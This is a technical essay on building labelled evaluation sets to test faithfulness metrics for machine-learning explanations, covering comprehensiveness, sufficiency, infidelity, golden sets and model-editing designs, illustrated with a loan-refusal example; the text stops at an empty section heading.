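# Building evaluation sets for the faithfulness of model explanations without a ground-truth metric

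## Why there is no agreed measure of faithfulness, and what a labelled set is for

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is an account of why the model produced it. Large neural networks do not provide one by default, so researchers have developed methods that derive explanations from a model's behaviour or internal activity. A language model will also write an explanation if a user asks for one. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what produced the output. There is no agreed way to measure faithfulness, so researchers who want to test a proposed measure build evaluation sets, which are collections of labelled comparisons in which one explanation is very probably more faithful than another.

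When a bank's model turns down a loan application, United States law requires the bank to send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The explanation behind that notice could take several forms. Importance scores attach a number to every field of the application or, where the input is text, to every token (a word or a piece of one). A rationale picks out the parts of the input that mattered, without numbers. A free-text explanation is a sentence or two, such as "the applicant recently missed a payment". If the bank uses a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text, called a chain of thought, is another possible form.

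### Faithful and plausible

Most later work takes its terms from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An applicant who is told she was refused credit because her credit history is too short will probably find that plausible, but the explanation is unfaithful if the model actually refused her because of her postcode.

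An explanation's usefulness is not a measure of its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though every highlight misreported what the model had relied on. The example is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect.

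### Three metrics and a reversal

A faithfulness metric is a procedure that gives an explanation a faithfulness score. Two of the best known come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Write s(x) for the model's score in favour of the output under explanation (here, refusal) on input x, and R for the selected part of the input. Then:

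comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness, because removing what the model relied on should lower the score, and low sufficiency, because keeping only what the model relied on should largely preserve the score. To apply the formulas to importance scores, DeYoung and colleagues select the top-scoring tokens. They either take as many as human annotators mark on average for that dataset, or take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and average the results.

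Neither formula uses human judgments of what the right reasons would be, and the results can conflict with those judgments. On movie reviews, the network's attention weights (internal weights that it places on each word) matched the human markings better than the scores from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Attention scored 0.417 and LIME 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129.

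Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric for importance scores directly. Let φ be the list of scores and I a random change to the input:

infidelity(φ) = E[ (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

The product φ·I is the change in the model's score that the importance scores predict, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

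These measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even in a simple case, although they all seem reasonable measures of the same thing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a loan applicant with four marks against her. A short credit history and high utilisation (large balances relative to her credit limits) add 4 points to her refusal score together, but neither adds anything alone. A missed payment adds 3 points and a run of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5, each independently of the other factors. Her score is therefore 9.5 points above that of an approved reference applicant. "Removing" a factor means replacing it with the reference applicant's value.

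Suppose the bank is choosing between two notices, each with room for two reasons.

| | Notice A: missed payment, recent inquiries | Notice B: missed payment, high utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Score after removing the named factors | 4 | 2.5 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 5.5 | 7 |
| Score with only the named factors kept | 5.5 | 3 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 4 | 6.5 |

Comprehensiveness ranks Notice B higher and sufficiency ranks Notice A higher because high utilisation and a short credit history have a joint effect. Removing high utilisation takes 4 points off the score, but keeping it without the short credit history adds nothing. Both metrics start from the same s(x), so the order depends only on the altered score, and converting points into probabilities doesn't change that order.

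Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders under different perturbations. With each of the applicant's four factors coded as 1 and its reference value as 0, we can compare two lists of importance scores for history, utilisation, missed payment and inquiries. The list (4, 4, 3, 2.5) gives the drop from removing each factor alone. The list (2, 2, 3, 2.5) splits the joint effect evenly, as Shapley values do (a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors). If the perturbation I removes one factor at a time, the unsplit list has infidelity 0 and the split list has 2. If I removes all four at once, the unsplit list predicts a drop of 13.5 where the real drop is 9.5, so its infidelity is 16, while the split list scores 0. Yeh and colleagues proved that, in general, the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on which perturbations the evaluator picks.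 Very small changes to single features make the model's gradient the best explanation, and a particular weighting over subsets of features leads to Shapley values.

### What the disagreement consists of

Shanklin and colleagues call metrics that conflict in this way rank-non-equivalent. Two metrics F and F′ are rank-non-equivalent if there exist a model score s, an input x and two explanations e and e′ of the same output such that e is more faithful than e′ according to F but less faithful according to F′. They construct a small case with a well-behaved score, one that never falls when another feature becomes active, in which every pair of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity is rank-non-equivalent.

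One contrived case is enough to satisfy the definition, so satisfying it does not show how often metrics conflict in practice. The evidence on that is patchier, but it also suggests that metrics conflict. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) shows four explanations of one film-review classification. A metric based on how many words must be deleted to flip the decision ranks LIME first, while sufficiency ranks it last. For free-text explanations, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two metrics gave opposite verdicts on 48 per cent of cases from a commonsense question set, averaged over four models. The conflicts ran in both directions, on average 104 one way and 46 the other, so one metric was not simply stricter than the other.

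Why do they disagree? To find out, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in a common form, the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν specifies the comparisons, which are the altered inputs to try. The assessment ℓ specifies which model response supports the explanation, and A combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the application without the named factors, and counts a fall in the score as good. Sufficiency uses the application with only the named factors, and counts a score that stays high as good. Infidelity averages over many perturbations and penalises the squared error of the prediction. Each rewritten metric has to rank every pair of explanations as the original does.

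Metrics might differ because their inventors disagree about what faithfulness is, because the inventors share an idea of it but fill in the details differently, or because the metrics measure the same quantity with different errors, as two thermometers might. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the differences lie mainly in the details. Measurement error cannot fully explain them, since the rewritten metrics reproduce the originals exactly and still define different quantities. The loan table shows the same thing, since every entry in it is exact. They also argue that an explanation must make a definite claim before its accuracy can be judged, and that a notice naming two factors does not. One reader may take the notice to mean that the refusal depended on those factors, another that those factors would have been enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency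 tests the second.

That argument seems right for importance scores and selected passages, the only forms Shanklin and colleagues cover. It is less convincing as a case against rival concepts, because the functional admits only metrics based on the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, and these unsurprisingly share a behavioural idea of accuracy. The concept itself is less settled for language models. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the reasoning text. A chain of thought could do well on one and badly on the other.

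The purpose of an explanation also doesn't always settle the details. For loan notices, Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for comparing the applicant with someone near the approval line, since the notice should show her where she fell short. They find no similar grounds for choosing how to split joint effects. Splitting them evenly produces Notice A, which omits utilisation. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would take 4 points off her score, more than correcting either factor that Notice A lists. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, Notice A gives her no reason to check it.

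### Labels without a metric

To choose between the metrics comprehensiveness and sufficiency, an auditor needs pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful, so that she can count how often each metric ranks it higher. If she labels the pairs by scoring them with a metric, she assumes what she set out to test. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox, because nobody can guarantee that one explanation is more faithful than another while the measurement of faithfulness is in dispute. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) similarly describes current work as having only proxies and no gold metric. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

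Their argument goes slightly too far. Someone who plants a particular cause in a model, or changes one word and sees the answer flip, can know that one thing about the model while understanding almost nothing else about it. This partial knowledge can be enough to build a labelled set, which requires less than a metric does. It needs only an ordering of two explanations that is very probably right. Chan and colleagues, for instance, pair explanations computed from the model with random scores.

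In the loan case, no one can label Notice A against Notice B without first deciding what a notice means. But we can label Notice A as more faithful than a notice that names two factors the model never reads. Removing Notice A's factors lowers the score by 5.5 points, while removing the unread factors doesn't change it. Keeping only Notice A's factors loses 4 points, while keeping only the unread factors loses all 9.5. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency now agree that Notice A is better. Labels are safest on pairs like this, but unfortunately these are also the easiest pairs for a metric to get right.

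The choice of evidence can reintroduce some circularity. If the labels come from deleting words and recording the drop in the model's score, comprehensiveness will perform very well because it is the same calculation.

### What a labelled set can test

Labelled sets are usually used to test metrics, because a metric can give statistically significant results and still be wrong. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models that an outside criterion had already ranked. A metric based on how much the answer shifts when the chain of thought is removed showed a significant difference between the models, but ranked them in the wrong order. Without the outside criterion, that result would have looked like a success. A metric can also track a different property. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that a normalised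 chain-of-thought metric correlated strongly with the models' accuracy on the task (R² = 0.74), which made them doubt that it measured faithfulness.

A judge, meaning a person or language model that decides whether explanations are faithful, needs the same scrutiny. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) ran three classifiers over the same 10,276 chain-of-thought cases. A text-pattern search rated 74.4 per cent of them faithful, a pipeline that added language-model judges to the search rated 82.6 per cent, and a separate model judge rated 69.7 per cent. Part of the spread is error, since the pattern search marks a case unfaithful whenever the wording matches none of its patterns. Part of it comes from a different standard, because the separate judge required the stated factor to carry weight in the reasoning. A labelled set can expose the errors, but it can show whether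 a judge applies the intended standard only if the set's builder has said which standard the labels follow.

Interpretability tools, which describe a model's internal activity, can be tested in a similar way. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation directly. They instead test counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on edited inputs. None of the three tools they tested led to better predictions than the transcript alone, although the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours.

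### One model, one input

Every label in such a set is a fact about a particular model on a particular input. Two banks may refuse the same applicant and both cite a missed payment. If only one bank's model gives weight to missed payments, the explanation is faithful at that bank and unfaithful at the other. Even at the bank whose model uses missed payments, the same explanation would be unfaithful for an applicant who had never missed one.

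Cheah and colleagues give an example in which the faithfulness labels swap between models. Each model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and is asked whether Jordan did it to be helpful or to take credit. If adding the word "secretly" changes a model's answer from helpful to taking credit, an explanation from that model that leaves out "secretly" is unfaithful. For a model that keeps its answer, the unfaithful explanation is the one that cites "secretly". They therefore build a separate dataset for each combination of model and source data, and they point out that gold labels computed once cannot be reused for other models or even for later training steps of the same model.

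A builder who moves to a new model, or a new version of the old one, can keep the inputs, the edits and the procedure, but needs new outputs, explanations and labels. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many evaluation methods assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, labels could be reused between models with identical predictions. But the predictions would have to match on every input, and two models that both refuse the same applicant have matched on only one.

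Since the labels are only very probably right, the builder also has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. The label error rate, η, is the share of labels in a set that are wrong. With a confidence threshold, the builder keeps a comparison only if the estimated probability that its label is right meets a set minimum. With a margin, the builder keeps a comparison only if the measured difference behind its label exceeds a set size. For example, Karvonen and colleagues label a claim that an edit changes a behaviour as true if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They leave edits in between unlabelled.

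## Pairs that are very probably in the right order

Chan and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring only that one explanation of a pair is more faithful with a probability close to 1. They then present a theorem that, when the labels are nearly certain, a metric's accuracy on the labelled pairs is nearly the same as its accuracy on pairs in general. Their definitions are useful and other researchers have adopted them, but the theorem has a gap, and a builder who relies on it can badly overestimate a metric's accuracy.

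### Diagnosticity with some doubt allowed

Let u and v be two explanations of the same output of the same model. Write u ≻ v if u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v if the metric F scores u as more faithful than v. The diagnosticity of F is

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

In words, it is the probability that the metric ranks u higher, given that u really is more faithful. A metric that never errs has a diagnosticity of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Since nobody can guarantee u ≻ v, Chan and colleagues weaken the condition and call the result ε-diagnosticity:

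D_ε(F) = P(u ≻_F v | P(u ≻ v) > 1 − ε)

An ε-faithfulness golden set is a collection of explanation pairs (u, v) in which each pair has a probability greater than 1 − ε that u is more faithful than v. With ε = 0.05, each pair must have more than a 95 per cent chance of being in the right order. The pairs must also be independent draws from one distribution. The estimate of a metric's ε-diagnosticity is the fraction of pairs in which the metric ranks u above v. If comprehensiveness does so in 6,000 of 8,000 pairs, the estimate is 0.75.

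The inner probability, P(u ≻ v), can be read in two ways. For two particular explanations and a fixed idea of faithfulness, u either is more faithful than v or is not, so the probability must describe either our uncertainty about that pair or how often the procedure that made it puts pairs in the right order. On the second reading, ε is an upper bound on the label error rate η that we should expect. This reading is more useful to someone building an evaluation set, because they can at least try to estimate a frequency.

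### Attribution methods against random numbers

Chan and colleagues make their pairs in four steps:

1. Draw a text at random from a test set, together with the classifier's prediction for it.
2. Draw an attribution method (a method that computes importance scores from the model) at random and run it on the text. Its scores are u.
3. Give each token a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. These are v.
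4. Add the pair to the set, and repeat until it holds 8,000 pairs.

Step 2 can use any of six methods: LIME, word omission, two variants of saliency maps, and two variants of integrated gradients. Word omission scores each word by how far the predicted class's probability drops when that word is removed. Saliency maps use the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and integrated gradients add up such gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. In the loan case, u might be LIME's scores for the applicant's four marks, and v would be four random numbers.

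Chan and colleagues ran the algorithm on three datasets (single sentences from film reviews, full-length film reviews and news articles) and two classifiers (BERT, a pretrained language model, and a small convolutional network, or CNN). This produced 48,000 pairs in total. With 8,000 independent pairs, the sampling error on a score of 0.75 is about half a percentage point. The error is probably somewhat larger for the film-review sentences, because the test set has only 1,821 of them and each appears in more than four pairs on average.

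The results, published in 2022, are averages over the three datasets:

| Metric | What it checks | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, CNN (%) | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in probability when the top words are removed | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Drop in probability when only the top words are kept | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Whether probability rises in step with importance as words are added | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
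| Correlation | Whether removing more important words lowers probability more | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | Share of words to remove before the class changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Decision flip, most informative token | Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should always adopt comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their advantage over monotonicity is less clear on accuracy alone, since monotonicity had the highest score in three of the six combinations of dataset and classifier. Its main disadvantage is that it takes more computation, with one model run for every word. The lowest score, 8 per cent, is mostly due to ties. Removing one word seldom changes the class, so both explanations usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

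The way the pairs were made also favored comprehensiveness somewhat. In about one pair in six, u comes from word omission, which finds the single word whose removal lowers the probability most. If comprehensiveness removes only the top word, no random list can score higher than u on these pairs. This is a mild case of the circularity that the golden set was supposed to avoid. A builder who uses removal-based methods to produce the better explanations should report diagnosticity separately for each method.

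### The error bound

According to the theorem, |D_ε(F) − D(F)| < ε. If it were true, a set with ε = 0.01 would give a metric's diagnosticity to within one percentage point, apart from sampling error.

The proof is short. Take pairs for which P(u ≻ v) is exactly 1 − ε, and let S stand for the fact that a pair is one of these. The metric can rank u higher on a correctly labelled pair or on a mislabelled one, so

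(1) P(u ≻_F v | S) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v, S)(1 − ε) + P(u ≻_F v | u ⊁ v, S) ε

That is only the law of total probability. Chan and colleagues write the right-hand side without S, which makes its first factor the definition of D(F):

(2) P(u ≻_F v | S) = D(F)(1 − ε) + P(u ≻_F v | u ⊁ v) ε

Collecting the terms in ε gives

(3) P(u ≻_F v | S) = D(F) + [P(u ≻_F v | u ⊁ v) − D(F)] ε

Both quantities in the square bracket are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and

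(4) |P(u ≻_F v | S) − D(F)| ≤ ε

The theorem has "less than" where line (4) has "at most". This difference doesn't matter because pairs in a golden set have a probability strictly above 1 − ε.

The problem is in line (2), where leaving out S replaces the metric's accuracy on the correctly labelled pairs in the set with its accuracy on all correctly ordered pairs. The two are equal only if the metric is as accurate on the selected pairs as on pairs in general. The proof depends on this unstated assumption, which is rather implausible because a builder selects pairs whose order is easy to be sure of, and the metric is likely to be more accurate on those pairs too.

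Suppose half of all pairs are easy and half are hard, and a metric ranks 95 per cent of the easy ones and 55 per cent of the hard ones correctly. Its diagnosticity is 0.75. A builder then keeps only easy pairs, each with just under a 1 per cent chance of being labelled the wrong way round, so ε = 0.01. The correctly labelled pairs contribute 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, to the metric's score, and the mislabelled ones add at most 0.01. The metric therefore scores about 0.94, but under the theorem it should score between 0.74 and 0.76. With perfect labels, the score would still be too high, at 0.95.

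Part of the theorem survives. Write D_S(F) for the metric's accuracy on the correctly labelled pairs in the set. Then |D_ε(F) − D_S(F)| < ε, by the same four lines, and therefore

|D_ε(F) − D(F)| < ε + |D_S(F) − D(F)|

The first term on the right is the error from wrong labels, and a stricter selection rule reduces it. The second is the error from unrepresentative pairs, which a stricter rule does not reduce and may well increase by removing more of the hard pairs. If some metrics lose more accuracy on hard pairs than others, even their ranking can change.

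Another problem is that D(F) depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. In the example, an even mix gave 0.75. With three hard pairs to every easy one, the same metric has a diagnosticity of 0.65. Chan and colleagues define diagnosticity for "any interpretation pair" and do not say how common each kind of pair is, so a metric has no single diagnosticity until someone specifies a population of pairs. An auditor choosing between LIME and integrated gradients needs to know how a metric does on pairs with one explanation from each method, but none of the 48,000 pairs is of that kind.

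### How small is ε?

Chan and colleagues never measured ε. They argue that it is "presumably small" because attribution methods, unlike random numbers, draw on the model's behaviour. This is a good reason to expect the attribution method to do better on average, but it isn't enough to estimate ε, which must depend on how many features the input has and how many of them the explanation names.

In the loan case, ε would be at least 1/6, even if the attribution method always found the best notice. The applicant has four marks against her, so there are six possible notices with two reasons each. Random scores produce each of them equally often, so one time in six the random notice will be identical to the one from the attribution method, and therefore equally faithful. Longer inputs are much safer. For an 18-word sentence, a random choice of four words matches a given four only once in 3,060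 draws, though it includes the single most important word 22 per cent of the time.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, report results that are hard to explain if the metric is reliable and ε is small. They reused the design but, instead of sampling, compared random scores with each of five attribution methods on every text. Their versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which rescale each score by the model's result on a blank input, had average diagnosticities of 0.394 and 0.349, so in most pairs the random scores did at least as well as the real explanation. On the film-review sentences, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.409 in their study and 0.754 in Chan and colleagues' study, both with BERT.

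Part of that gap may come from differences in set-up. Zhao and Aletras used neither LIME nor word omission, and their formulas turn negative drops into zeros, which creates more ties. But a score below one half is ambiguous in any case. Suppose a metric finds the truly more faithful explanation with probability d, whichever way round the label is, and never ties. Its score on a set with label error rate η is

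d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η

This falls below 0.5 when the metric is worse than chance and most labels are right, or when the metric is better than chance and most labels are wrong. We can't tell which from the score alone. Zhao and Aletras mainly blame the metrics, and propose softer versions that partly mask each word in proportion to its importance. These score higher, at 0.529 and 0.462, but both are still close to chance.

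They also concede that random selections are sometimes more informative than real ones. In one biomedical abstract, the top fifth of words ranked by the attribution method DeepLift was full of repetitions, many of them function words such as "from" and "in". The random selection was more varied and scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.853 to 0.813. If the random words did matter more to the model, the pair was labeled in the wrong order.

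More recent figures for language models also suggest that ε is well above 0.01. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that attribution rankings beat random rankings on 91 per cent of targets in a deletion test and on 78 per cent in an insertion test. If the tests were perfectly accurate, ε would be 0.09 for deletion and 0.22 for insertion, but both tests are themselves faithfulness metrics, so some of the losses may be errors in the tests. The paper also cites a 2024 proof that a class of attribution methods, including integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at certain tasks, such as detecting whether a model uses a spurious feature. A method that fails at such a task isn't necessarily less faithful than random numbers. But the proof weakens the inference from "computed from the model" to "very probably better", and integrated gradients supply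 the better explanation in about a third of the pairs that Chan and colleagues made.

Estimating ε directly requires a model whose reasons are already known. Chan and colleagues mention linear regression as a possible source of true explanations for future work. Running their algorithm on such a model and counting the pairs it puts in the wrong order would measure ε, but only for that model.

### Damaging an explanation in other ways

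An explanation can also be damaged gradually, by adding noise, rather than replaced outright with random numbers. For images, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) took heatmaps from an established attribution method, mixed in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent random noise, and treated the order from least to most noise as the true ranking. A metric passes if its scores put the six versions in that order.

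Several metrics failed, and some reversed the order almost completely. One test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and heatmaps from GradCAM, a common method for explaining image classifiers. It measured how much accuracy the classifier loses when the highest-scoring pixels are removed. The loss should shrink as noise increases, so a rank correlation of −1 is perfect. The plain removal metric had a correlation of +0.81, and ROAR, which retrains the classifier on images with those pixels missing, had +0.99. A metric proposed by Zheng and colleagues, which first fine-tunes the classifier on randomly masked images, had −0.60. All of these metrics recovered the order perfectly when they kept the highest-scoring pixels and removed the others.

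The usual explanation for such failures is that an image with a hole in it is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so its response is little guide to the missing pixels. That is plausible here, but it assumes that the original heatmap was good, since noise can't make a bad explanation much worse. The perfect scores in the other direction are some evidence that it was, but they too come from a metric. The labels also apply to averages, because Zheng and colleagues average each version's scores over a whole dataset before ranking the versions. Averages can be in the right order even when many individual pairs are not. This makes the labels safer than those of a golden set, but they test only whether a metric can compare methods, not whether it can compare two explanations of one output.

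Free-text explanations need a different kind of damage. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that random text cannot work as an explanation, so they edit the model instead. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, kept the text readable by withholding information from the language model that writes the explanations. A separate classifier decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The language model normally sees the picture, the sentence and the classifier's answer, but for the damaged versions they gave it only one of the three.

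Their own metric rewrites the sentence in the way the explanation implies and checks whether the classifier's answer changes accordingly. It scored the full-input explanations at 0.126 and the three deprived versions at −0.055, −0.200 and −0.245. A second metric, which tests whether answers and explanations are similarly robust to noise, also ranked the full-input explanations first. A third, leakage-adjusted simulatability, measures how much an explanation helps another model guess the answer, with a correction for explanations that give the answer away. It got the order wrong by a small margin, scoring explanations written from the answer alone at 0.068 and the full-input ones at 0.047.

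Sia and colleagues say that full input does not guarantee a faithful explanation. The generator has no access to the classifier's internals, so even its best text is an informed guess about why the classifier produced its output. The order is probably right on average, but I would not put the probability near 99 per cent for any one picture.

A stronger design starts from an explanation that is correct by construction. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) studies explanations that describe an image classifier's output through concepts, which are directions in its internal representation, each with an importance weight. The classifier's last layer is linear, so its weights explain that layer perfectly, with each weight vector's direction as a concept and its length as that concept's importance. Kumar and Ahuja first randomised the importances,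 then the concepts as well.

They compared three metrics, each meant to reconstruct the classifier's output from the explanation. The table gives the percentage of images for which the reconstruction has the right top class.

| Metric | The layer's own weights | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval (from earlier work) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 97.6 |
| ICE-Eval (from earlier work) | 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
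| SURF (proposed by Kumar and Ahuja) | 100 | 97.5 | 1.3 |

C-SHAP-Eval scores a completely nonsensical explanation far above the perfect one. ICE-Eval detects random concepts but not random importances, because its formula doesn't use importances. Damaging one component of an explanation at a time shows which components a metric ignores. The results also depend on which output the builder checks. Under SURF, random importances hardly changed the top class, but the rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual scores of all the classes fell from 1.00 to 0.13.

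SURF's success is less impressive than it looks, because its reconstruction formula is the same as the last layer's formula, which guarantees the layer's weights a perfect score. The failures of the other two metrics are more informative, because the perfect explanation is almost certainly more faithful than the fully random one.

### What a pass is worth

When the labels are credible, failing this kind of test is strong evidence against a metric. For example, a metric that rates random concepts above the classifier's own weights is not measuring faithfulness. Passing shows only that the metric responds to that kind of damage, which it may do for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

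Sia and colleagues ran two measures of text similarity, BERTScore and METEOR, alongside the faithfulness metrics. Both compare an explanation with one that a person wrote, which measures plausibility at best. They still gave the highest scores to explanations generated from the full input, with 0.888 on BERTScore and 0.245 on METEOR, against 0.885 and 0.233 for the nearest version generated with information withheld. Withholding information made the explanations less like human ones and presumably less faithful, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

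Random importance scores have a similar weakness. Scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 look different from the output of most attribution methods, which may give a few words high scores and the rest almost nothing. A metric that measured only how uneven the scores are could therefore tell the two lists apart without using the model at all. A builder can easily prevent this by shuffling the attribution method's own scores among the words, so that the two lists contain the same numbers and differ only in which words receive them.

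Even well-matched random explanations don't solve the auditor's original problem. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each rank about three-quarters of the random pairs correctly, but they still rank Notice A and Notice B in opposite orders. Both notices name factors that the bank's model really uses, so a metric's success against random numbers is very weak evidence about whether it would rank the two notices correctly.

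## Changing a model so that the right explanation is known

Evaluators can know why a model gave an answer if they choose the reason in advance and edit the model to answer for that reason. Zaman and Srivastava make two edited copies of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one copy is unfaithful to the other. The faithfulness labels therefore come from the edits rather than from a metric. The labels are only as reliable as the edits, and published results show that some edits fail.

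### Two copies with the same answer

The simplest example is the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" One copy of the model receives the new fact that Rihanna is a researcher, the other that she is a lawyer, and both should answer no. "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is then a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but not of the second's, and the reverse is true of "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer". Zaman and Srivastava test a metric by applying it to both explanations on one of the copies and checking whether that copy's own explanation scores higher. The metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does. A tie counts as half, so random scoring gives 0.5.

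The two explanations differ in one word and both are false in the real world, so a metric gains little by judging plausibility. The label also depends on the copy. A metric that looked only at the text would rank the two explanations the same way on both copies, so it would score exactly 0.5 on a set that tested every pair on both. Zaman and Srivastava note that either copy is usually enough, but their formula uses only one, so a metric could still raise its score by relying on wording.

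The Rihanna question belongs to FactCheck, a task built from an existing collection of simple facts. Zaman and Srivastava do not give its size. They built three more tasks.

Object Counting has 1,000 questions, such as how many of "apple, dog, grape" are fruit. One copy of the model has the ordinary facts, so it counts the apple and the grape and answers 2. The other has learned that an apple is an animal and a dog is a fruit, so it counts the dog and the grape and also answers 2. Half the questions have a number as the answer, and the rest are about whether all or any of the items belong to a type.

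Multi-hop Reasoning has 200 questions that take several steps to answer. In "Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood?", Eastwood has seven children in both copies, while Baldwin has three in one and four in the other. GPT-4o wrote the altered facts and the explanations, and Zaman and Srivastava checked them by hand. Any fact that depends on the altered one has to change too. For example, if an actor's birthplace changes from Scotland to India, its distance from Washington must also change. The labels can be very safe even when the difference in faithfulness is tiny, since both explanations make the same comparison and only one number is wrong.

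Analogy, which also has 1,000 questions, differs from the other tasks because only one copy of the model can serve as the test. The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with either Tonga or France. The first copy keeps the real capitals. The second has learned that the capital of France is Lyon, but still treats Paris as a city in France. For the second copy, the faithful explanation is that Paris is a city in France as Athens is a city in Greece, and the unfaithful one is that both are capitals. The first copy can't be used because the city explanation could be faithful to it as well. The faithful explanation therefore always has the city wording, so a metric that happens to score that wording higher will do very well whether or not it measures faithfulness.

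### Editing the prompt or the weights

Zaman and Srivastava mainly use in-context editing, which puts the new fact at the start of the prompt with an instruction to use it. The weights stay the same, so the "edited copy" is the original model plus a line of text, which stays in the prompt while the metric runs. This method takes little compute and can express any fact that fits in a sentence.

The alternative is MEMIT, which finds the layers where a model stores facts and changes their weights. It can make thousands of edits at once. Because it leaves the prompt unchanged, the result is closer to what most people would mean by a model with a different reason. But each fact must fit a template of subject, relation and object, which rules out the multi-hop task, and the method needs careful tuning for each model.

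Whichever method a builder uses, the edit may not take hold, and the damage differs by task. If the new fact about Rihanna doesn't take hold, the copy answers yes and neither explanation fits, so the failure is at least visible. In Object Counting, a copy whose edits failed still counts the apple and the grape and still answers 2. The label is then the wrong way round, but the answer doesn't show it, because the pairs must have identical answers to be comparable.

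Zaman and Srivastava check the edits by comparing the two explanations' perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. If the edit worked, the faithful explanation should have the lower perplexity. This was true of nearly all pairs on FactCheck, a smaller share on Multi-hop Reasoning, and a still smaller share on Object Counting. On Analogy it was true of under half the pairs, and Zaman and Srivastava say that their prompt-editing results for that task are unreliable.

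The check can err in both directions. With in-context editing, the faithful explanation nearly repeats a sentence already in the prompt, so low perplexity may reflect copying and doesn't show that the answer depended on the fact. On Analogy, "the capital of France is Paris" is so common that it may have low perplexity even after a successful edit.

We can check this more directly by changing the question. If we take the apple off the list, a copy that accepted the edits should still answer 2, while a copy that ignored them should answer 1. Zaman and Srivastava mention that other researchers test edits through their consequences, but say that building such tests for their own tasks would take too much work. The work would probably be worthwhile, because published success rates are a poor guide. *ScEdit* (2025), a benchmark that moves from "what" questions to "how" questions, reports that every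 editing method it covers does worse on it than on the usual tests. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik found in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* that the ranking of editing methods can change with the measure of success and the number of edits made at once.

Builders should also confirm that the model gives the expected answer. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's worked examples, the question is whether *The Hunger Games* was P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book, and the explanation is that he died 30 years before it was published. That explanation supports answering no, but the model's top answer is yes, with a probability of 0.59. The explanation therefore can't be faithful, whichever fact the copy received.

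### How the metrics did

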